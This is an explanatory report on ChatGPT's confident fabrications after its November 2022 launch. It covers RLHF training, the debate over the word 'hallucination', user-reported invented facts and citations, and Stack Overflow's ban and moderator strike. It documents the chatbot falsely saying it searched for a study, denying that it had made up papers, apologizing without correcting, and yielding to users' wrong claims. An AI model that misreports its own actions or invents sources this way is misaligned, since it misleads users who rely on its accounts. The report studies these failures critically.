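# Early public encounters with ChatGPT's confident fabrications

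## What ChatGPT was at launch and what counts as a fabrication

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others. The model writes a reply by extending the conversation a fragment at a time. Within days, users noticed that many replies were false and that the wording gave no sign of it. Some replies cited books and articles that did not exist.

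OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT as a free research preview and asked users to report bad output, with a contest offering up to $500 in credits for the best feedback. The first limitation listed in its launch post was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", so OpenAI had disclosed the problem before the public encountered it. The company gave three reasons why the problem was hard to fix. One was that reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, supplied no source of truth.

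OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. The launch version could not access the web, so its replies drew only on the conversation and the numerical weights set during training. When a user asked for the date of a treaty or for five articles on a drug, the model composed an answer without checking it against a catalogue or database. Browsing first became available in March 2023, to people on a waiting list, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

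### How OpenAI trained the model

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as an earlier model, InstructGPT, but collected the data slightly differently. The launch post gives no figures for ChatGPT, so the best guide to the scale of the work is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

The question "What was the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation?" can be followed through every stage. Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI who is well known in his field but not outside it, so few texts contain the answer. The replies described at each stage are illustrations.

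In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge quantity of internet text, as OpenAI explained in February 2023 in *How should AI systems behave*. OpenAI later noted in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that none of this text is labeled true or false. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably obey requests. If a user types an instruction to write a story about a princess, for example, GPT-4's base model is likely to extend the instruction with words such as "about a princess who loves horses", according to OpenAI. Given the question about Kalai, a base model might supply a title, or it might add a second question about who supervised the thesis, since lists of questions are common on the web.

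The next stage was supervised fine-tuning. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. For InstructGPT, the company had hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts in supervised fine-tuning. In the example, a trainer types the question about Kalai, looks up the dissertation, and writes a courteous sentence with its title and year. Training then makes that sentence, and others with the same form, more likely in response to similar questions.

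OpenAI then built a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several answers people will prefer. Staff picked a random model-written message from conversations between trainers and the chatbot, sampled several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. For the Kalai question, the set might include the right title, a wrong title in a tidy sentence, a wrong title with a paragraph about its contents, and "I don't know". The reward model receives the trainer's ranking but not the reasons for it.

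What it learns is a single score r for each answer. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two responses have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means about a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead about 88%. Ouyang and colleagues found that such models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labelers whose rankings had trained them, and 69.6% of the choices of labelers held out of training. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a person's ranking about as well as another person would have.

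The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In the InstructGPT version, a penalty grows as the model drifts from its supervised predecessor, which limits how much it can change to raise its score. That version used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, and no human judged the individual answers. OpenAI ran several rounds of ranking and reinforcement for ChatGPT. After this training, the model's reply to the question about Kalai depends on what pretraining left in the weights about him, what kind of answer the trainers had demonstrated, and whether they had tended to rank a confident title above "I don't know".

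### Fabrication, abstention and calibration

A fabrication is a specific false statement, or a source that does not exist, that a model presents as confidently as a true one. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT about Kalai's dissertation for *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). ChatGPT, by then running a much later model, GPT-4o, gave the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. Both were wrong, the year by one. Two other companies' chatbots gave different titles, also wrong. If a model with no basis for a birthday answers "September 30", it is bluffing, whereas "sometime in autumn" is a weak answer.

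A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Citing a real article with the wrong year or volume is a different kind of error, since a reader can still find the article.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as a model's refusal to provide an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on questions that models should not answer directly, uses broader grading rules that count both saying "I don't know" and pointing out a fault in the question. By that standard, one of OpenAI's launch samples contains an abstention. Asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506 before playing along with the premise. InstructGPT, given the same prompt, described how excited Columbus had been to visit.

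Counting abstentions separately from wrong answers can reveal large differences between models with similar accuracy. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

Calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the example of a weather forecaster. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days. Likewise, 70% of the answers to which a calibrated model assigns a 70% probability should be correct. A model needs less knowledge to be calibrated than to be accurate. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can correctly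 decline a question in that language, while a model that knows some Māori has to estimate how confident to be in its answer. Chatbot users normally see only the wording of an answer, so even a model with well-calibrated internal probabilities could mislead them if it phrased every answer with the same degree of confidence.

### Four failures that early reports mixed up

In his April 2023 blog post *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, the programmer Simon Willison listed logic puzzles, basic arithmetic, citations and links as places where systems like ChatGPT "fail spectacularly". The list is a reasonable warning to the public, but it groups failures that have different causes and are detected in different ways.

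A wrong fact is the hardest kind of fabrication to catch, because the reader has to know the answer or look it up. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

An invented source is much easier to check, since searching for its title is usually enough. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, Robin Emsley (2023) described asking the chatbot for literature to support its suggestion that antipsychotic treatment affects the thalamus, a region of the brain. It supplied five references, one of which was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could not find three of the other four in PubMed or Google Scholar, and the digital identifiers led to unrelated papers. ChatGPT also gave some wrong answers about the content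 of real publications. Emsley observed that false references had drawn most of the attention because they are the easiest falsehoods to detect. Research on early ChatGPT therefore measures invented references better than it measures wrong facts, which may have been just as common.

Missing knowledge often doesn't explain a faulty calculation. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, which can be found by counting the letters in the question. DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and other chatbots answered as high as 7. A wrong sum stated confidently technically meets the definition of fabrication, but more facts in the training data would not have prevented it, and anyone with a calculator can catch it.

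A refusal need not contain any falsehood. ChatGPT refused some requests as inappropriate, others because it lacked the ability, and others because it had no answer. Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023) reproduces a reply in which the chatbot said, correctly, that it could not browse the internet. In the same sessions it produced what the post calls "completely fake publications by me". Refusals could also mislead. OpenAI warned in its launch post that the model might claim not to know the answer to a question but answer correctly when the question was rephrased. On 15 December 2022, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had become less likely to refuse questions, but did not specify which kind of refusal it meant.

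### The dispute over the name

"Hallucination" was the technical term before ChatGPT existed, and it began as praise. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* recounts that researchers first used it for the detail their software added when it sharpened low-resolution pictures of faces. In work on language, the word came to mean output unfaithful to a source text. Ouyang and colleagues used it in this narrow sense in 2022, for information that a model made up in tasks such as summarizing, where the input contained everything it needed. The public sense is wider, as in the Merriam-Webster definition that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala quote in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023): "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm".

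Clinicians disliked the word "hallucination" because it implies perception. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake one for reality. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for incorrect details that a patient supplies without realizing they are wrong. That term implies memory instead, and language models have no episodic memory to lose, so de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, accept it only as a comparison of outward behaviour. They also exclude cases in which the model repeats an error from its training data.

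*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper, uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This makes confabulation something an experimenter can test. The three birthdays given for Kalai fit the definition. A popular misconception that a model repeats every time does not, and the researchers attribute it to a separate mechanism.

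Emsley wanted harsher language, "fabrications and falsifications", taken from the US Office of Research Integrity. The office defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating, changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. These terms fit the damage to the scientific record, but they come from misconduct rules, which concern people who could have acted otherwise. Emsley conceded that "confabulation" would be the better term where there is no malicious intent. Willison was less concerned with this distinction and argued for telling the public that ChatGPT will lie, because people understand that warning, though taken literally "lie" implies that the model knows the truth and hides it.

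On 6 December 2022, within a week of the launch, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to ChatGPT in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*. Frankfurt used the word for speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. In his account, a liar cares what is true and steers the listener away from it, while a bullshitter, in the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, hides a lack of any real interest in whether the statements are true. The term therefore applies to ChatGPT's true answers as well as its false ones, because both come from the same process, which is directed at plausibility.

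Andrew Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to truth, but nobody calls that bullshit. Routledge reads Frankfurt correctly on motive, since Frankfurt held that the bullshitter always misrepresents "what he is up to". Routledge adds that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps a traveller find north by following a magnetic field. For example, after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word is also the true one. This works much less well for Kalai's dissertation, because too little text exists to make the true title the most probable one. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Routledge less than the two titles suggest, since they had already noted that models seem to pick up some ability to tell true from false as a by-product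 of training. Their evidence was that when researchers asked a model to check its own answers, it did far better than chance.

"Fabrication," in the everyday sense of something made up, describes the text without implying anything about the model's inner workings. This is useful when the evidence is mostly text.

### Timeline, November 2022 to June 2023

The dates of product changes are those in OpenAI's release notes.

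- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview.
- **By 6 December 2022:** Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bans answers written with ChatGPT.
- **15 December 2022:** OpenAI announces an update that makes ChatGPT less likely to refuse questions.
- **9 January 2023:** A further update promises "improved factuality".
- **30 January 2023:** OpenAI announces another gain in factuality, along with better mathematics.
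- **14 March 2023:** GPT-4 becomes available to paying subscribers; free accounts stay as they were.
- **23 March 2023:** OpenAI starts giving people on a waiting list plugins, including an experimental web browser.
- **12 May 2023:** Web browsing begins to reach all paying subscribers as a test feature.
- **June 2023:** A US judge fines lawyers $5,000 for filing legal research that cited invented cases.

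## First-hand reports from users, journalists and researchers

Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT had more than a million users by the night of 4 December 2022, four days after its release. Many were testing it, usually by asking a question whose answer they already knew or looking up a source it had cited, and then posting the result online.

### Wrong facts

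On 3 December the news site Mashable published Mike Pearl's *The ChatGPT chatbot from OpenAI is amazing, creative, and totally wrong*. Pearl had asked what color to paint the uniforms of the Royal Marines in a scene from the Napoleonic Wars. ChatGPT answered dark blue, but the marines wore red. It reliably gave the right answer when he asked for a country's capital or the height of a mountain.

The linguist Mark Liberman published a longer reply to the same question in Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*. The reply included a caution that the exact shade of blue might vary with the period and the unit, so the painter might want to research the uniforms. A painter who took that advice would have discovered the mistake, but the wording expressed doubt only about the shade, so a reader would naturally assume the uniforms were blue.

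A writer for Fast Company asked ChatGPT "What was the first TV cartoon?" several times and got a different answer each time. One answer was *The Flintstones*, a real cartoon from 1960 that was not the first. Another was *The Adventures of Peg o' the Ring*, supposedly broadcast on 30 April 1933. Some of the shows it named never existed. Someone who asked only once would have seen one title with a precise date and no sign that asking again would produce a different one.

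### Invented sources

Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, asked ChatGPT about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had made up. She told NPR in December 2022 (*A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*) that the reply was so specific and looked so scholarly that she checked whether the phenomenon was real. The references named well-known physicists, but the publications listed under their names did not exist. ChatGPT could not have been repeating an error from its training data, as it may when it gives a wrong date, because nobody had written about the phenomenon.

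Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, had studied the link between media attention and citations since graduate school. In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?* (2023), he described asking ChatGPT whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT said they can and cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in which tweeted articles received 9% more citations on average. Davis had never heard of the study. He searched the literature and the AAAS's press releases for 20 minutes, then asked an editor at *Science*, the association's magazine, who did not know of it either.

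In spring 2023 the same thing began to happen to news organizations. A researcher wrote to a *Guardian* journalist about an article the journalist had supposedly written a few years earlier, which was missing from the paper's website. In *ChatGPT is making up fake Guardian articles. Here's how we're responding*, Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, listed possible explanations, such as a new headline or a removal on legal grounds. The paper searched extensively and questioned the journalist before concluding that ChatGPT had invented the piece. Moran wrote that the article "seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it" (quoted in MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group*).

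NPR (2023) reported a similar case, in which ChatGPT invented a story about woodworkers and credited it to an NPR reporter. In a third, more serious case, described in the *Washington Post*'s *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal* (2023), a lawyer in California asked for a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone. ChatGPT named a real law professor, made up an incident on a class trip, and cited a nonexistent *Post* article from March 2018.

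These newspapers could determine whether an article had existed because they kept their own archives. An ordinary reader who can't find an article has weaker evidence that it was fabricated, since real articles also disappear from websites. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT fabricated references. Researchers later measured that by checking its references in bulk.

### Arithmetic, counting and puzzles

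*A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) reproduces a reply in which ChatGPT said that 103 is not a prime number. ChatGPT correctly defined a prime as a number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, but then said that 103 is divisible by 3 and 101, when it is divisible by neither. Asked to multiply 16, 38, 42, 22, 20 and 19, ChatGPT gave 164,079,320. The correct product is 213,480,960. The wrong answer has the right number of digits and correctly ends in zero, so a reader who only glanced at it would have no reason to doubt it.

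ChatGPT also failed a common riddle. The speaker was 6 when their sister was half their age, is now 70, and asks how old she is. ChatGPT answered 73, but the sister is three years younger, so she is 67.

ChatGPT could also decline to answer when it had enough information. In one example from Borji's archive, it was told that Mike's mother had four children, three of whom were Luis, Drake and Matilda, and was asked to name the fourth. It replied that nobody could determine the name without more information, although the answer is Mike. The launch version could therefore decline to answer, but had more difficulty doing so when it was warranted.

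### What happened when users objected

OpenAI had advertised that the dialogue format let ChatGPT "admit its mistakes," but users found these admissions no more reliable than its answers.

When Davis asked for the source of the AAAS study, ChatGPT apologized and wrote that it could not find any such study. The retraction was correct, but ChatGPT could not have searched for the study because it had no access to the web. When Davis asked how the mistake had happened, ChatGPT blamed its training data, which ended in 2021. Davis noted that this does not explain why it invented a study. He argued that the apology had turned bullshit into a lie, since it admitted the fabrication. Kubacka disagreed in the comments, arguing that a system with no notion of truth cannot lie and that mentions of AAAS studies are simply common in texts of that kind. By her account, the apology is also just a likely continuation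 of the conversation, not a confession. Another commenter, Natan Slifkin, had asked ChatGPT whether it had made up several papers he could not find, and it replied that it never made up papers.

When asked about its own fabrications, the chatbot gave Davis a true retraction and Slifkin a false denial. Even if such self-checks beat chance on average, as Narayanan and Kapoor had noted, a user can't tell from a single reply whether it is true.

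ChatGPT sometimes apologized for an error without correcting it. Asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, it answered that Jupiter is less dense, then contradicted itself by giving densities of about 1.33 grams per cubic centimeter for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn. The same reply said Saturn was less than half as dense as Jupiter, which is nearly right. When the user pointed out the contradiction, ChatGPT apologized and withdrew the statement about Saturn, saying it had meant to compare Jupiter with Earth. It did not correct its false answer about Jupiter.

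ChatGPT could also give up a correct answer when a user insisted on a wrong one. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of research on ChatGPT and GPT-4, describes an experiment in which researchers argued with the chatbot and found that its beliefs and disbeliefs were not robust and that users could shift them. But Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, observed it keeping a wrong answer through several rounds of correction, and Borji listed apologizing, correcting the answer and maintaining it as possible reactions to the same complaint. These reports show that pressure could move ChatGPT in either direction, but not how much pressure it took or how often it abandoned a correct answer.

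### Why the errors were hard to notice

Readers often judge an unfamiliar source by its style and detail, and distrust clumsy prose, vagueness, or a lack of names and figures. This works fairly well with human writers because ignorance tends to show. Someone who has never read about tweets and citations would struggle to invent a suitable institution, a believable effect size and a sentence in the right academic style. A scholar could do it, but would be risking a reputation. A language model can invent a figure such as 9% as easily as it can recall one, and it has no reputation to lose. ChatGPT's answers therefore included the details that normally suggest a writer has done the reading, whether or not any source existed.

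ChatGPT itself rarely warned users that it might be wrong. Bang and colleagues saw it tell users that its prediction was uncertain when it did not completely understand a language, so Borji slightly overstated the problem in writing that it had no way to show uncertainty. In the cases above, though, it either did not hedge or hedged about the wrong thing, as with the shade of blue.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans asked ChatGPT for a biography of himself and called the result "plausible, almost entirely untrue", according to VentureBeat. Few other readers could have spotted the errors. Narayanan asked it basic questions about information security, his own field, and found most of the answers plausible but wrong. He concluded that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". This is the main reason so many early reports came from specialists testing ChatGPT on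 their own subjects.

### Good answers

Many people who published ChatGPT's failures were also impressed by it. Davis asked it whether childhood vaccination causes autism and wrote that it "nailed this topic", including the flaws in the original study. Liberman got sound answers about whether lions lay eggs and which ticks carry Lyme disease, and judged ChatGPT much better than GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in the cases he checked. Platformer called ChatGPT "loudly and confidently wrong" in a piece about Stack Overflow's ban, but found that it did nearly everything else well, from fixing code to writing a theme song. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, used it to help with a syllabus and a grading rubric, and described it to NPR as an "omniscient, eager-to-please intern who sometimes lies to you".

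ChatGPT sometimes rejected a false premise, as in OpenAI's launch sample about Columbus. *Technology report* (2023), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, gives another example. When asked about Richard Nixon's decision to invade Canada, ChatGPT replied that there was no factual basis for it. Borji asked for a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). ChatGPT replied that the problem was unsolved, and did not change its position when he pressed for an answer. Borji mentions this as a limit on its creativity, but the response was correct at the time.

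OpenAI's launch post included a sample conversation, chosen to show what ChatGPT could do, in which a user asked how to fix a fragment of code. ChatGPT asked what the code was supposed to do and whether this was all of it. OpenAI conceded in the post that such questions were unusual, since the models usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant. The user then suggested that the fault lay in a channel, a pipe through which parts of a program pass values to one another. ChatGPT replied that one potential issue was that the code never closed the channel, although the fragment's second statement closes it. Its confident-looking fix was to add another close command, but the code is in Go, where closing a channel twice makes a program crash.

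Results on legal questions were more mixed. SCOTUSblog, which covers the US Supreme Court, put more than 40 questions to both ChatGPT and Google. ChatGPT described the court's Second Amendment law accurately but got a 2020 copyright decision and a 2021 antitrust decision wrong. Google did better overall. ChatGPT's accuracy on factual questions roughly follows how much people have written about a subject, which fits the example of Kalai's dissertation. The arithmetic errors and the Royal Marines answer do not fit this pattern.

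### Collecting the failures

In January 2023 the scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis opened a public collection of errors by ChatGPT and similar models. They wrote in Communications of the ACM that reports were scattered across social media, that other scientists had no access to whatever OpenAI had gathered, and that no small group could think of every test. The two had been examining language models for about three years, with simple arithmetic in mind, but had never thought to check whether the models could count. When people tried it, they found that ChatGPT could not reliably count to four.

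Contributors had to name the model, describe the error, and supply a screenshot or the text. They did not have to give the date of the conversation or the number of attempts, and the collection left out successes. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that some entries were unconvincing and said they preferred to include too much.

Borji sorted examples, mostly from Twitter, into eleven categories, including logic, arithmetic, factual errors, coding and humor. He called the choice of categories arbitrary, and some of his entries are also open to dispute. He classed an essay about a new type of blue wolf discovered by scientists as a hallucination, but the prompt had asked for that essay, and the user might have wanted fiction. In another example, five birds sit on a branch and someone shoots one. ChatGPT answered that four would be left, while Borji gave the correct answer as none, because the others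 fly away. The archive is still useful as a list of things to test, but the number of entries in a category does not show how common that failure was.

### Why a pile of examples cannot give a rate

If each of the first million users asked ten questions, a 1% error rate would have produced 100,000 wrong answers and a 30% error rate three million. Either number is more than enough to fill social media with screenshots for weeks, so the stream of examples would have looked similar. The same reasoning applies to screenshots of brilliant answers.

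The posts were also a biased sample. People share what is funny or alarming, so "it takes 9 women 1 month to make a baby", an error quoted in Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do*, is more likely to be shared than a slightly wrong date. People also can't share errors they don't notice. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) distinguishes visible failures, to which the user reacts, from invisible ones, where the user leaves satisfied with a wrong answer. Almost all anecdotes are about visible failures. Striking errors were therefore probably overrepresented and ordinary ones underrepresented, so the posts could make errors seem either more or less common overall than they were.

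Repeating a test was of limited use because, as OpenAI had warned, the same prompt could succeed on one attempt and fail on another, and because the model kept changing. Early users found that ChatGPT would write a program that rated white men as the best scientists, and OpenAI quickly changed the response to a refusal. Borji found that an older version had failed a question about a trophy that would not fit in a suitcase, while the version of 30 January 2023 got it right. Someone who repeated a well-known failed prompt a month later and got a good answer could not tell whether OpenAI had altered the model or the reply had varied by chance. Few users noted in their posts which version they had used.

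Axios reported that one unnamed expert put the frequency of hallucination at 15% to 20%. That figure is hard to use without knowing which questions the expert had in mind.

Bang and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, made one of the first systematic attempts to measure ChatGPT's performance rather than rely on anecdotes. They tested the 15 December 2022 version on questions from standard test sets. OpenAI had not yet released a programming interface, so they used the public chat page, which limited them to 30 to 200 samples per task. On 9 of 13 test sets, ChatGPT beat earlier models that had no task-specific training. Its accuracy averaged 63.41% across ten kinds of reasoning but varied widely. It correctly answered 26 of 30 questions about time and 8 of 30 that required combining several facts. For mathematics, the paper's text gives a score of 7 out of 30,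 but its table gives 13.

The researchers' most useful result for interpreting the anecdotes is that ChatGPT's scores depended on how they worded the questions. When they posed 30 questions that required generalizing from examples, ChatGPT got none right, but it got 20 right when they explicitly asked for a reasonable inference. The same change raised its score on a set of deductive questions from 19 to 28 out of 30. A screenshot of a failure under the original wording would have been accurate but a poor guide to what ChatGPT could do.

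The team tested truthfulness with 66 questions from TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out popular misconceptions. ChatGPT failed to answer truthfully 35.38% of the time. With so few questions, the margin of error runs from roughly 25% to 48%, and the rate on everyday questions could be quite different because these were chosen to be misleading. ChatGPT correctly judged 46 of 50 scientific claims about COVID-19. It often declined to judge claims about the social side of the pandemic, and was right on 22 of the 30 it did judge.

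## Stack Overflow's ban and the studies that tested its reasons

Most of the early screenshots came from people trying ChatGPT out. On Stack Overflow, however, people were posting its answers to strangers' questions about real programs, and the strangers might act on them. Moderators banned the practice within a week of ChatGPT's launch, arguing that the answers were often wrong but looked right, and that there were too many for volunteers to check. Researchers later tested parts of that argument.

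### How the site works

Programmers answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow for free. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Upvotes earn the author reputation points, which unlock privileges. Users with 10,000 points gain limited access to moderation tools, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The official moderators, who can delete posts and suspend accounts, are volunteers too. Users elect some of them and the company's staff appoint the rest. In June 2023, Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, had 538 moderators.

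Points encourage people to answer questions, but also to post as many answers as they can. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a thread on a Python programming forum, one participant warned that users and bots could post ChatGPT's answers to build up standing and later use that standing to spam.

Before ChatGPT, writing a plausible answer took some knowledge and at least a few minutes, which limited the number of bad ones. ChatGPT removed most of that effort but did not speed up checking. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, spent about 216 person-hours labeling 517 ChatGPT answers to Stack Overflow questions, or 25 minutes per answer. They labeled every sentence, which a moderator would not need to do, but even at five minutes each, checking 3,000 answers would take 250 hours of expert time.

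### The temporary policy of December 2022

The moderators called the posting of ChatGPT's answers "substantially harmful" to the site and to people looking for correct answers, because too few of the answers were correct. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quoted that part of the announcement. Willison put a longer extract on his blog on 6 December, in which the moderators wrote that the answers "typically look like they might be good" and were very easy to produce. They said many people were posting answers without being able or willing to check them. Spotting a bad answer often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject, and the volume had "effectively swamped" the volunteers.

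The ban covered everything on the site except the "about me" text in user profiles, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT posts for incorrect content*. Moderators would sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT after the announcement, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". They did not say what the sanctions would be, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*. They described the policy as temporary until staff and users had discussed a final one.

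By June 2023, Stack Overflow's help pages allowed moderators to suspend people for up to 30 days without warning for pasting in ChatGPT's text, and to remove such answers even if the poster credited ChatGPT. The site also imposed a 30-minute wait between answers, which the help pages attributed to the influx of machine-written ones. *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (jlericson, 2023) quotes these pages.

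The moderators published no error rate, and the only quantity in their explanation was "thousands", for the number of answers. They could hardly have produced a fair rate at that point, because moderators mostly see posts that users report or that they happen to notice, and correct ChatGPT answers give people little reason to look closely.

The moderators' point about volume helps justify the clause about acceptable posts. To sanction only the bad answers, volunteers would have had to read all the answers closely, and they could no longer keep up with that work. A rule based on origin avoids that close reading, but it also removes correct answers, which would help someone with a broken program no matter who wrote them. The rule works only if moderators can tell which answers came from ChatGPT.

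Many users seem to have accepted the ban. Its announcement had a net score of 3,677 upvotes by June 2023, according to DevClass, a news site for software developers. Participants in the Python thread weighed a similar ban against judging each answer on its merits and treating unhelpful ones like any other unhelpful post. A reply supporting a ban because ChatGPT "has no concept of correctness" drew 17 likes.

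### Recognizing ChatGPT's text

When Kabir and colleagues showed programmers a ChatGPT answer beside a human one, the programmers identified ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They went by its formal tone, tidy structure, length and occasional strange mistakes. Moderators have a harder task because they usually don't have an answer known to be human for comparison, and an error rate of one in five would be far too high for suspending people.

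On 29 May 2023 the company told moderators to stop using automatic detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The instruction was private until Stack Exchange (2023) published it that July. Staff had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the detectors attributed 32% of them to a machine, give or take six points. The error rate rose to around 50% if moderators acted whenever either of two detectors raised an alarm, and fell to about 12% if they required several to agree.

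The test was good, but the company misinterpreted the result. The 50% is the share of human-written posts that get flagged. In its instruction, the company treated it as the share of flagged posts that people had written, which can be a very different number.

Suppose a detector flags 32% of human answers and 90% of ChatGPT's. If moderators run it on 1,000 answers, 50 of them from ChatGPT, it will flag 45 of those 50 and 304 human answers, so 87% of the accusations will be false. If they run it only on answers that already look suspicious, and 800 in 1,000 of those came from ChatGPT, it will flag 720 of the 800 and 64 human answers, so 8% of the accusations will be false. Moderators who used detectors to confirm a suspicion could therefore have been right most of the time. The real share of false accusations would probably be higher than 8%, because human answers that look suspicious to a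 moderator may also be the ones that detectors misclassify.

The two sides went on to argue largely about this. Zoe, a Stack Overflow moderator in Norway, told DevClass that because detectors were unreliable, most of the moderators' methods relied instead on patterns of behavior and other techniques. According to Zoe, the company never produced data showing that the detectors' errors had led to wrongful suspensions.

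The company did offer indirect evidence. It cited research in which detectors misclassified between 45% and 80% of writing by non-native speakers of English, and it compared suspensions with participation by country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for using ChatGPT as their share of activity implied, compared with 2.7 times in Bangladesh, 1.75 times in India and 0.6 times in the United States. In a reply to the published instruction, one user suggested that ChatGPT use might simply be more common in some countries. The company had assumed that use was equal everywhere, and it did not release the raw data.

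Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, also told DevClass that the use of detectors had coincided with a sharp rise in suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before. This is similarly ambiguous, because a faulty detector would drive newcomers away, but newcomers are also the people one would expect to paste in ChatGPT's answers to earn their first points.

### The strike of June 2023

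The May instruction covered much more than detectors. Moderators were to stop suspending people for posting machine-written content in general, unless the poster freely admitted to it or the text contained clear evidence, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date. Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers, as long as they based the case on quality and didn't mention ChatGPT. The company conceded that this left enforcement "in pretty rough shape".

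The ban stayed in place, but Mithical, a moderator on several of the network's smaller sites, told IT Brew that the company had forbidden moderators to enforce it in almost all cases. Moderators also objected that the policy they had to follow was secret, while the public version, posted a day later, asked only for a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspensions.

On 5 June 2023 they went on strike. Zoe counted 15 of the 24 active moderators on Stack Overflow, the network's busiest site and the one with the ban, among the strikers. The company first told DevClass that 11% of moderators across the network had stopped work, and later gave IT Brew a figure of 22%. Zoe's count and the company's can both be right, since hers covered only one site. By 9 June more than 1,100 people had signed the strikers' open letter. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, a program that catches spam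 across the network, and Mithical said that in many cases spam was staying up for half an hour or more.

Not everyone supported the strikers. In I Like Kill Nerds' *I Have No Sympathy For The Stack Overflow Moderator Strike* (2023), a user argued that people who had spent years closing valid questions and deleting good answers could not claim to be protecting quality. Others suspected the company's motives, since its chief executive had written a few days earlier that about 10% of staff were working on products that used generative AI. A commenter under the published instruction made the strikers' case that the company would not tolerate errors from detectors but was letting through answers from an equally unreliable model, as though accurate moderation now mattered more than accurate content.

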